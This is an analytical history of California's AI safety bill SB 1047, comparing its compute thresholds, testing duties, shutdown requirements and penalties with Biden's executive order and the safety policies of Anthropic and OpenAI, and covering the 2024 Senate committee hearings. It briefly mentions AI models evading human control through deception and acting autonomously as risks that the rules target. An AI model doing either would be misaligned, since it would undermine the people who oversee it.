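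The company could make the finding if, for example, the new model would do worse on every relevant test than a smaller model that was plainly harmless. It then had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it could not make the finding, it had to take a series of precautions before training the model, such as preparing the means for a full shutdown. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

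By Wiener's account, people said very little about the bill for its first three months, but some early readers noticed these duties. DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), a law firm's summary from February 20, lists the safety determinations first among developers' obligations. ITIF attacked the perjury clause and the list of precautions the same month. None of these provisions had been in the outline, SB 294, so a technology executive could have found little to object to in it in September and still opposed the bill in February. The silence that met SB 294 is therefore weak evidence that the industry had accepted the requirements that followed.

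SB 1047 would have given the state less power to inspect labs than the outline proposed. The reviewing body became the Frontier Model Division, which would read developers' yearly certifications. The outline would have let the state audit labs, but under the bill developers would arrange their own audits. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, asked Wiener to let the Division audit developers or to require independent auditors.

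Wiener wanted to go beyond voluntary commitments because the public could not tell whether companies were keeping them. In a February 2024 interview, *California leads in U.S. efforts to rein in AI*, Semafor asked him why companies that already limited their models needed regulation, and he answered that "we don't exactly know what the companies are doing." That is a good argument for disclosure, which the outline already required. To justify the duties he added by February, he also needed to show that some companies would take too few precautions even if the public could see what they were doing.

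The table compares the outline with SB 1047 as introduced, drawing mainly on a copy of the bill, State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

| Subject | SB 294 outline, September 13, 2023 | SB 1047, February 7, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a level of computation to be chosen later | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and others of similar performance or general capability |
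| Before training | The state might require evidence about risks and safeguards | The developer decides whether it can rule out a hazardous capability, and takes precautions if it cannot |
| Tests and warning signs | Companies disclose their tests, safeguards and plans for improvement | A safety and security protocol names the tests, the results that would rule out a hazardous capability, and the conditions for a full shutdown |
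| Oversight | An unnamed body reviews disclosures and can audit labs | The Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology, reviews yearly certifications and publishes summaries |
| Security | Protection from skilled attackers, including foreign governments | Cybersecurity suited to the model's risks, including attacks by skilled adversaries |
| Liability | Developers who fail to take precautions are liable, and may share liability with malicious users | The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties |
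| Know-your-customer rules | "Prudent" checks by cloud companies | Written procedures for checking customers who use enough computing power to train a covered model |
| Prices | Nothing | Public prices and no price discrimination by cloud companies and frontier developers |
| CalCompute | A research cloud that draws on the public universities | A public cluster that the Department of Technology hires consultants to create |
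| Jobs and inequality | Further steps, without details | No corresponding duty |

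## The federal and industry frameworks the bill borrowed from

When Scott Wiener published SB 294 in September 2023, he left the size threshold blank and described most of the safety duties in a sentence or two. By February 2024 he had several new documents to draw on for SB 1047. President Biden's executive order on AI supplied the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its definition of a large computing cluster and much of its know-your-customer rule. The bill's tests and precautions resembled those that leading AI companies had promised the White House and written into their own policies. Supporters could therefore say that Wiener was mostly turning existing promises into law, but opponents replied that he was going further than any of those promises.

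### The 10²⁶ threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Commerce Secretary had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or planned to. These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

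- making it much easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically in powerful cyberattacks
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president some power over private industry for national defense, but here he used it only to collect information. A company whose model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the test result and any safeguards it had added, but it could still release the model.

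Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

Wiener adopted Biden's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but left out the lower one, 10²³, for biological models. The omission was odd because biological weapons were among the first harms his bill listed. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times Biden's biological threshold but a hundredth of Wiener's. However, a lower threshold would also have covered small companies and perhaps university laboratories, and Wiener was presenting SB 1047 as a bill for a handful of rich developers.

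The bill's hazardous capabilities follow the three examples in Biden's executive order fairly closely, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes a model commits on its own. Wiener added thresholds of mass casualties for the weapons and $500 million in damage for the other two, along with a catch-all for threats of similar severity.

Wiener explained his choice of threshold to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024. A model's average performance rises predictably with the computation used to train it, he said, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. Tests by developers and outside auditors had found warning signs in existing models, though not hazardous capabilities. He concluded that developers should start testing for those capabilities once they trained a model larger than any that existed. This is a good argument for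 a threshold somewhere above the largest model at the time, but it doesn't show that danger begins at 10²⁶, a round number that federal officials had already chosen.

Supporters also made the threshold sound further away than it was. Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far were believed to have used only about 10²⁵ operations. A June staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the threshold at roughly ten times the computation used for any existing model. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described covered models as "substantially more powerful" than existing ones. But the common estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10²⁵, and Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation from public information,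 put Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10²⁵. The threshold was therefore perhaps twice the computation used for the largest known model, and developers would reach it soon.

The European Union's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, set a lower threshold than California's. Under the act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. GPT-4 was probably over the European threshold and well under California's. The Assembly committee's staff called the two thresholds comparable, but California's was ten times higher, and in 2024 several companies had models between the two.

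Biden and Wiener also dealt differently with the threshold going out of date. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from fewer operations each year. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to update the definition regularly. Wiener's February version of SB 1047 attached the words "in 2024" to the number and also covered models likely to do about as well on common benchmarks, so that a 2027 model that matched a 10²⁶ model of 2024 would still count, however little computation it took. The drawback was that developers would have to guess which benchmarks mattered, whereas they could count their own operations. In June the Assembly committee assigned a state office to update the number.

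### Large clusters and their customers

Biden also required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together theoretically do 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

At its theoretical peak, a cluster that just met this definition would take 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days, to train a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters are slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. At 35% of peak speed, the training would take about 33 days.

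A cluster of this size was very large for its time. It would need 100,000 chips if each did 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chip makers also advertise rates up to four times higher for less precise arithmetic under favorable conditions, and at the highest of these rates about 25,000 chips would be enough. Neither Biden nor Wiener specified which rate to use.

Wiener copied most of the definition. In the February print, the connection speed was missing the words "per second" and read "over 100 gigabits". The March version included them. Wiener left out the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, so an operator could not avoid the bill by spreading a cluster over two connected buildings.

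Biden wanted cluster owners to report their clusters, but Wiener used the definition to try to make them identify their customers.

The know-your-customer rule came from another part of the same order. Biden told the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. The provisional test for such a model was again training with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities.

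Biden listed the records that resellers would have to keep for those identity checks, and SB 1047 has nearly the same list. Both lists include the customer's identity, email address and telephone number, the internet addresses used, and the date and time of each access. They also include the means and source of payment, including any "virtual currency wallet or wallet address identifier", a phrase that two drafters are very unlikely to have written independently.

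Wiener changed who had to be checked. Biden had relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, which don't extend to purely domestic business. A state has no such limit, and Wiener's rule applied to every customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, including an American startup. Cluster operators would also have to:

- ask for the customer's business purpose
- assess whether the customer meant to deploy a covered model (in June, "deploy" became "train")
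- keep the records for seven years and give them to the state on request
- be able to shut the customer's work down in an emergency

The borrowed numbers left a gap in the rule. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, has a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a quarter of the bill's threshold for clusters. Yet at 35% of peak speed it could train a 10²⁶-operation model in about four and a half months. A customer could have trained a covered model there without the operator having to ask who they were. The customer would still have had a developer's duties, but the rule was meant to catch people who would ignore those duties.

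### What the companies had promised

On July 21, 2023, Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their AI systems, partly with independent experts, for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks before releasing them. They also promised to guard unreleased model weights against thieves and disloyal employees, help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, and share with governments and one another what they learned about managing risk.

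The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, such as GPT-4. Wiener's decision to cover only models beyond the current frontier therefore had a precedent in terms the companies had accepted. He also adopted the promises on testing and protecting model weights.

But the companies didn't promise the White House that they would hold back a model if a test went badly. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI said in their own policies that they would.

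Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, six days after Wiener published SB 294. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic put its own models at level 2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but weren't much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed a limited ability to act autonomously. Anthropic would test for these abilities during training, at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms). If a model reached level 3 before the required protections were ready, Anthropic would pause.

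OpenAI followed on December 18 with a first version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and would stop developing a model that remained critical. It promised new tests after every doubling of effective compute.

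Several parts of SB 1047 resemble these policies. A developer would write down in advance which tests it would run and what results would rule out a hazardous capability. It would allow a safety margin, as Anthropic did, because a model can be more capable than its tests show. It would also test versions that experts had modified to bring out dangerous abilities. The bill's main question was whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is close to Anthropic's comparison with search engines and textbooks. Wiener told the Judiciary Committee that he had modeled the duties on best practices "pioneered by leading developers", though he didn't name these two policies there.

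SB 1047 left out persuasion, and in one respect it required less than OpenAI had promised. Starting from GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, OpenAI's rule would call for new tests at roughly 4 × 10²⁵ and again at 8 × 10²⁵. SB 1047's compute threshold would not have covered a model of either size.

The larger change was who made the decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own danger levels, judged their own results and could revise their policies. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Under SB 1047, a developer would still run the tests, but the legislature would define the harms and a court could decide whether the developer had acted reasonably.

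### NIST and the AI Safety Institute

In January 2023 NIST, the federal standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework that Congress had asked for in 2020. It divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital buying diagnostic software, for instance, would put someone in charge of the risks, work out which patients the software might harm, measure its errors and decide what to do about them. The framework is voluntary, covers AI of every kind and lets each organization decide how much risk to accept.

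SB 1047 gave this guidance legal force. As introduced, it defined "covered guidance" to include applicable guidance from NIST and the new Frontier Model Division, industry best practices, and standards from standard-setting bodies. Developers had to incorporate all of it when deciding whether a model was safe to train without further precautions, and had to implement all of it if they couldn't conclude that the model was safe.

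That was a poor use of NIST's framework. An organization can follow the framework by choosing the parts that fit its situation, but it is hard to say what implementing all of it would mean. It was also unclear, as the industry coalition complained, which industry practices would count. The bill's definition included precautions taken by "developers of comparable models", so a cautious company could have raised the legal standard for its competitors by improving its own policy. If Anthropic tested its models every three months, for example, a prosecutor might have argued that Meta had to do so too.

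Wiener deliberately kept the definition open, arguing that the field was changing too quickly for anyone to specify yet all the right guidelines or which organizations would write them. The Judiciary Committee's staff accepted the aim but thought the language was arguably too vague. The Assembly committee's rewrite in June required developers only to "consider" guidance from NIST and other reputable bodies.

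Biden's order also gave NIST 270 days, until July 26, 2024, to produce a generative AI companion to its framework, write guidelines for red-team tests of dual-use models, and start developing benchmarks for dangerous abilities in biology and cybersecurity. The AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST, led much of this work. The Commerce Department named the institute's first director on February 7, 2024, the day Wiener introduced SB 1047.

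The March version of the bill gave the institute's findings a legal role. A developer that had wrongly found its model safe could still count as compliant if it had made the error in good faith, reported it and stopped running the model. It lost that protection if it had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the AI Safety Institute, had already identified it when the developer released the model. So if the institute had already reported that models of a certain kind could design toxins, a developer that released such a model couldn't later claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

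The coalition's request that California wait for the institute was reasonable in April, because NIST's deadline was less than four months away. NIST published a set of guidelines that July. On August 29, the day the Senate gave SB 1047 its final vote, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models before and after release. But the guidelines and the agreements were both voluntary, so waiting would have given the legislature better standards to refer to but no one to enforce them.

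### Did the bill only codify existing promises?

Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 promoted practices "already in use by leading companies". The committee's staff pointed out that the companies the bill would regulate had committed to "similar safeguards". They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. He said OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4.

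The Assembly committee's staff were more careful in June, writing that the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Outsiders had little way to check those claims.

The table compares the main promises with the version of SB 1047 that the Judiciary Committee considered in April.

| | Executive Order 14110 | White House commitments | Anthropic and OpenAI policies | SB 1047, April 2024 |
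|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Report the results of red-team tests | Test before release, partly with independent experts | Test repeatedly as models grow | Test after training, under a written protocol |
| If the danger is too great | Report it | No stated promise to stop | Delay release or stop development | Do not begin training, or do not release |
| Copies that others modify | Counts models that are easy to modify | No specific promise | Tests allow for some modification | Prevent critical harm from derivative models too |
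| Who judges | The company, with reports to the Commerce Department | The company | The company's executives and board | The developer first, then the Attorney General and the courts |
| Penalty designed for unsafe release | None | None | None | Fines, court orders and possible deletion of the model |

The supporters were largely right about testing and security, because a company that kept all its promises would already have been doing most of the technical work. Their claim fails in the last two rows of the table. The Attorney General could ask a court to fine a developer up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The Attorney General could also seek court orders, including one to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the version that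 reached the governor applied the same percentages to the cost of the computing power used in training.

Whether the claim holds also depends on the company. When Wiener introduced the bill, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed conditions for stopping. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and Amazon, pledged to set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model. These commitments strengthened the supporters' claim during the bill's passage, but the Seoul pledges were voluntary as well. In *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, published in Fortune that August, Brice (2024) wrote that SB 1047 would be the first in the country to require such companies to test large models for safety.

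The industry coalition told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 was more "far-reaching" than any company pledge, federal guideline or foreign law to date, because its definition of a covered model included any fine-tuning by downstream customers.

The coalition was right that Wiener had gone beyond the commitments and federal guidance, but its reason was only partly right. The bill treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative model and placed most duties on the original developer rather than the customer who made the copy. The developer had to take precautions against what customers might do. This extended developers' responsibility, especially for a company like Meta that gave its weights away. The comparison with other countries is weaker. The European Union's rules were binding, carried fines and applied at a tenth of the computation, though California's were stricter in requiring a developer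 to decide about safety before it began training.

Wiener answered that the duties applied only to the very few developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train. Most AI startups, and everyone who only built applications, would have "zero new duties". This was a good reply to the fear that the bill would burden the whole industry. He repeated that the companies it did cover had pioneered the practices themselves, but that didn't answer the coalition's objection. A company willing to promise a test may still object to a law that lets the state sue over how the company ran it.

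A better defense of the bill is that it was meant to add the legal force that promises lack. A company that keeps its promises takes on the expense of testing and the delay, while a less careful competitor does not. A law puts the same burden on both. By this argument, SB 1047 did more than codify promises, and supporters who called the duties familiar were understating what they wanted to achieve.

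### The threshold after 2024

President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting threshold, on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The revocation would not have affected SB 1047, because Wiener had written the number into the bill instead of referring to the order.

Less than a month later, xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated that training it took between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which made it one of the first models known to have passed the threshold. xAI trained it in Memphis, Tennessee, on a cluster that had started with 100,000 chips, almost exactly the size implied by Biden's definition. In July 2025, Epoch estimated a similar figure for Grok 4. Epoch based these estimates on the number of chips and the length of training, because most developers have stopped publishing the number of operations.

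In April 2024 the industry coalition told the committee that the bill's thresholds would be obsolete within a year. Encode Justice told the same committee that larger models would emerge soon. Wiener wanted the threshold to cover such models as soon as developers built them, so the arrival of Grok 3 ten months later doesn't by itself prove the coalition right.

The coalition had a better point when it said that size is a poor measure of risk, because a fixed threshold would miss a dangerous model that was efficient enough to fall below it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its weights for each word fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). That is roughly a sixth of the computation estimated for GPT-4, yet DeepSeek-V3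 did better than the original GPT-4 on many benchmarks.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the enrolled text of SB 1047, allowed for this in part. It required a state agency to issue a new computation threshold by January 1, 2027, and review it every year. But the agency could not lower the $100 million cost condition, so the law would not have covered a cheaper model, however capable it was.

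Wiener kept the threshold in his next AI safety bill, SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

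## The first text in the Senate policy committees, February to April 2024

Two Senate committees considered SB 1047 in April 2024, and no member of either voted against it. The Judiciary Committee reviewed the March 20 text, which required developers to decide before training whether they could rule out a dangerous model. Industry groups said this would make frontier models impossible to train. The committee's staff thought the groups had misread the bill, but agreed that much of it was vague and suggested stronger audits. Wiener rewrote several clauses before the Governmental Organization Committee heard the bill on April 23.

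### What a developer would have had to do

Suppose a company wanted to train a model in 2025 with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the bill's threshold. The Judiciary Committee's staff summarized what the March 20 text would require of the company, and the April 16 print has the full wording of the clauses that remained.

Before training a model, the company had to determine whether it could make a positive safety determination, the finding that it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability. It could do so by showing that the model would be weaker than either a plainly harmless model or one that already had the finding. Neither comparison would help a company that was trying to build the most capable model yet. The second comparison would have become more useful over time, because each large model that passed its tests could have been used as a comparison for weaker ones.

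A company that made the finding had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed state oversight office. Perjury, a felony in California, requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. To use the bill's protection for good-faith errors, the company had to report the mistake within 30 days of finishing training.

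The staff expected that most developers would be unable to make the finding before training. Those developers could still go ahead, but first they had to:

- protect the model from theft, misuse and unsafe modification
- be able to shut it down promptly
- follow all the "covered guidance" from government, industry and standards bodies
- write a safety and security protocol and give the Division a copy
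- put senior employees in charge of carrying out the protocol, and conduct audits as appropriate

The protocol had to describe the company's tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. Even with all this in place, the company could not start training if there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause critical harm.

The shutdown duty was a particular problem for companies that release their model weights, such as Meta. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. Meta could have complied by switching off its own machines if "a person" meant the developer, but if it meant anyone, Meta would have had to stop copies it could not locate.

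After training, the company had to run the tests in its protocol. If the tests ruled out a hazardous capability, the company could then make the safety finding and send the Division its methods and results. If they did not, it could release the model only after adding reasonable safeguards against critical harm, including harm from modified versions. It also had to set requirements for people who modified the model and, as far as reasonably possible, make sure investigators could trace any harm to the model and its user.

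For example, the tests might show that the model could guide a chemist through making a nerve agent. The company might then train the model to refuse such requests, block suspicious customers and stop customers from fine-tuning it. If testers could still get the instructions easily, the company would probably have had to keep the model private.

While a model lacked the safety finding, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify every year that the company was complying. The certificate had to describe the dangers the model might pose. The company also had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. Incidents included unauthorized copying of the model's weights, a critical failure of the company's controls, and a model behaving unsafely for a sustained period without a user asking it to.

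### Fines, damages and court orders

The maximum fine was 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for each later one. If a company spent $100 million on computing and other non-labor costs and $40 million on staff, a court could fine it up to $10 million for its first violation and up to $30 million for each later one. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so it was unclear whether a company that missed both an incident report and a yearly certificate had broken the law once or twice.

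These fines depended on what the developer had spent, not on how much harm it had done. If a first violation led to a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage, this company would have paid at most $10 million in fines, or 2% of the damage. The court could also award damages to the victims, which was the larger threat.

The April version of the bill limited court orders to cases of harm or imminent threat, but it did not limit fines in this way. The Attorney General could therefore have sued to fine a company that skipped its tests, even if nothing had gone wrong.

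Wiener also anticipated that a developer might put a risky model in a subsidiary with no money. The bill required courts to hold affiliated companies responsible too if the companies had structured themselves to limit liability unreasonably and that structure would keep the state from collecting.

### The catch-22

The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill's duties before training were contradictory. A developer has to train a model before testing it, but the coalition said the bill would prohibit training until the developer had found the model safe. In its letter to the committee, the coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

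The staff replied that the bill only required a developer to determine *whether* it could make the finding. A developer that could not make it could still train the model if it took the precautions. The staff were right about the text, and their reading also fits the rest of the bill better, since the precautions for models without a safety finding would have had little purpose if nobody could train such a model.

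A stronger objection is that a developer that took the precautions still had to judge, before the model existed, whether an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the committee that developers would have to anticipate risks before anyone knew what the model could do.

A developer can limit a risk without knowing how large it is. If it keeps the model's weights on a well-guarded cluster and lets only a few trusted employees use the model, a dangerous ability found in testing is unlikely to hurt anyone. Biologists likewise choose a secure laboratory before they know everything about the germ they will study. But the developer could not know in advance how much protection a court would consider reasonable.

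Despite the staff's explanation, the Chamber of Commerce again told its members the day after the hearing that the bill would require developers to make a positive safety determination before training (CalChamber, 2024).

### What the staff wanted changed

The staff accepted that the danger warranted legislation. Chamber of Progress had written that the bill forced developers to guard against "imagined threats" with "no basis in reality". The staff answered by citing the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which the heads of leading AI companies had signed. Those signatures make it hard to dismiss the subject as fantasy, though they do not show how likely a catastrophe is.

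The staff's main criticism was that developers would struggle to work out what the law required. They asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used" when a developer checked whether its model performed well enough to be covered. They also thought Wiener relied too often on the word "reasonable". A developer had to "reasonably exclude" a danger, allow a "reasonable margin for safety" and adopt "reasonable safeguards". Courts often use the word in injury cases, where they can compare a driver or a doctor with thousands of others, but in 2024 there were only a handful of frontier developers to compare.

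The staff also found the covered guidance too open-ended. They asked Wiener to revise the certificate rules because these differed for findings made before and after training. A developer had to submit the post-training certificate "within 90 days" and no more than 30 days after release, but the text didn't say when the 90 days began.

The staff wanted the bill to be stricter on oversight. The March text let developers decide when an outside audit was appropriate. The staff suggested authorizing or requiring audits by the government or accredited outsiders, and giving the Frontier Model Division more resources.

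The Future of Life Institute, which wanted audits so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework", asked for three other changes:

- remove the $500 million minimum for damage from cyberattacks and from crimes a model commits on its own
- count property damage from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as mass casualties
- limit the influence of private donors on CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, because the likeliest donors were the companies the bill would regulate

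The institute objected to the $500 million minimum on practical grounds. A test might show that a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, but it is hard to tell from such a test whether an attack would do $300 million of damage or $600 million. Without any minimum, however, helping with a small ransomware attack on one hospital might have counted as a hazardous capability, and far more models would have failed their tests.

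Wiener had adopted none of the institute's four requests by April 16.

### A common definition of AI

The Judiciary Committee insisted on its own definition of artificial intelligence. Dozens of AI bills were moving through the legislature, and California law did not define the term. The staff wanted the bills to use the same definition, as lawmakers had arranged a few years earlier for "social media platform".

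They compared definitions from California's privacy agency, Congress, NIST, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The version they worked out with Wiener and others describes AI as an engineered or machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. It adds that such a system "may operate with varying levels of autonomy". The March text had said "designed to operate" instead of "may operate", which might have excluded software with no autonomy.

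The change made little difference to SB 1047. A spam filter is AI under either definition, but no spam filter takes 10²⁶ operations to train. The definition mattered more for bills that applied to AI of every size. The legislature used AB 2885 to add a very similar definition to several state laws that year.

### The Judiciary hearing

The staff listed nine opponents of the bill and 41 supporters, including its three sponsors. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups, startups and investors. The staff's summary mentioned support from "labor organizations", but the list included only one, a council of ironworkers' unions. The opponents were all business or trade groups. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were on neither list under their own names, though Wiener told the committee that Google and Meta were members of Chamber of Progress.

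The committee's chair, Democrat Thomas Umberg, said he had received two letters against the bill and "a bazillion phone calls", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). He called SB 1047 one of the most important bills of the year and said that California's rules would probably become the country's. He still allowed each side only the usual two main witnesses, with two minutes each.

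Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who was 19, said that society had failed to rein in social media and that, with Congress stalled, California was responsible for overseeing AI. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund said that four years earlier OpenAI's models had struggled to count to ten, and that they could now write software. Wiener had also brought Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to answer technical questions, but nobody called on him.

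Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would be liable even if someone else had bypassed a model's safeguards. She also warned that the bill might hold back the American companies whose AI could protect Californians from dangerous models built elsewhere.

The witness for Chamber of Progress thought the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of the models. She also argued that the bill would protect big, established companies from newcomers that trained their own models, because most of its duties did not apply to "derivative" models, which are built from an existing model.

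Wiener found it odd that a group funded by the largest technology companies was complaining that the bill helped those companies. This was a fair point about the group's motives, but it did not answer its argument. The argument was wrong in one respect, because Google would have had the same duties as any newcomer when it trained a new frontier model. But a startup could have avoided most of those duties by fine-tuning Google's model instead of training its own covered model, which might have made some startups more dependent on Google.

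The witness added that computing would become cheaper, so within a few years the threshold would cover small companies too. The bill's benchmark test made this concern more serious than she suggested, because it covered any model that could match the performance of one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match the 2024 model with an eighth of the operations. If the original cost $100 million to train, the new one would cost about $12.5 million, even if chip prices did not fall.

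Wiener repeatedly told senators that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million. That figure was an estimate of what 10²⁶ operations cost at the time. Neither the March nor the April text made cost a condition, so his assurance would have become less accurate every year as computing got cheaper.

### The senators' questions

Dave Min, a Democrat who had worked on banking law, doubted that the state could carry out the bill. He said California paid its bank regulators less than the federal government did, and nobody was pleased with how they had handled the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. He feared that companies would treat compliance with a weak state agency as a formality, then cite California's law as a reason for Congress not to pass a stronger one. Because the state was short of money, he advised Wiener to limit the bill to what California could do well.

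Wiener replied that he was asking the state to supervise AI companies less closely than it did banks. Developers would have to test their models responsibly, and the Attorney General could sue if they didn't, but they would not need a license or government approval to train or release a model. The state would therefore need less expertise, though the Division would still have had to read technical certificates, write guidance and advise the Attorney General on violations.

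Roger Niello, a Republican, said he respected the effort but could not support the bill yet. He brought up the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the computer HAL refuses an astronaut's order, and said what had seemed fanciful then was now real. He objected that California could not prevent a catastrophe if the other 49 states and the rest of the world did nothing. Wiener agreed that a treaty would be better, but thought California had enough of the industry to make a start.

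Aisha Wahab, a Democrat who had worked in technology, called the bill a starting point and said $500 million was a very high threshold for damage. María Elena Durazo, also a Democrat, asked what the bill would do for the many Californians who still had no internet access. Wiener pointed to CalCompute, the rules on fair pricing, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's separate bill on discrimination by algorithms.

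Umberg asked the most detailed questions. He did not believe the state could have everything running by January 1, 2025, and wanted to phase the bill in. Wiener was willing to delay some parts but not the safety tests. Umberg also worried about joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect full damages from any one of the responsible parties. His example was a disaster for which an American company was 1% at fault and a foreign company 99% at fault. If the victim could not collect from the foreign company, the American one might owe everything.

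The committee voted 8 to 0 and kept the roll open for Umberg, who had already left. The final count was 9 to 0, with two members not voting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Consent Calendar* (2024) for April 16 lists 11 members. Niello had said he would not vote yes, and Scott Wilk, the Republican vice-chair, later said he had abstained, so the nine ayes must have come from the committee's nine Democrats.

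### The texts of April 8 and April 16

The April 8 text adopted the new definition of AI, added coauthors and removed the words "in 2024" from the main computing threshold, all changes that Wiener had accepted at the hearing. He had meant to delete those words in his March 20 amendments, which also corrected the definition of a computing cluster. If they had stayed, a developer might have argued that the threshold applied only to models trained that year. The bill kept "in 2024" in the benchmark test, where it fixed the level of performance that a later model had to match.

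The larger revision came on April 16. It counts as author's amendments, but Wiener was mostly responding to Umberg:

| Umberg's concern on April 2 | Text of April 16 |
|---|---|
| The state could not be ready by January 1, 2025 | No general delay, but the Division has until July 1, 2026 to issue guidance on which models the bill covers |
| The covered guidance is vague | Standards bodies, academics and nonprofits no longer count as sources, and the rest must be relevant to potentially hazardous models |
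| The computing threshold will go out of date | The Division can explain the threshold but cannot change it |
| "Reasonable cause" to sue is not a defined term | The Attorney General may sue on finding a violation |
| A company that is 1% at fault might pay everything | The general clause on joint liability is gone, but the one on affiliated companies stays |
| One clause protects honest errors and another may not | An honest error that the developer reports in time does not count as unreasonable |
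| A state agency would write instructions for juries | The Judicial Council, which runs the courts, may ignore the agency's proposals |
| Victims could not get punitive damages | Courts may award them |

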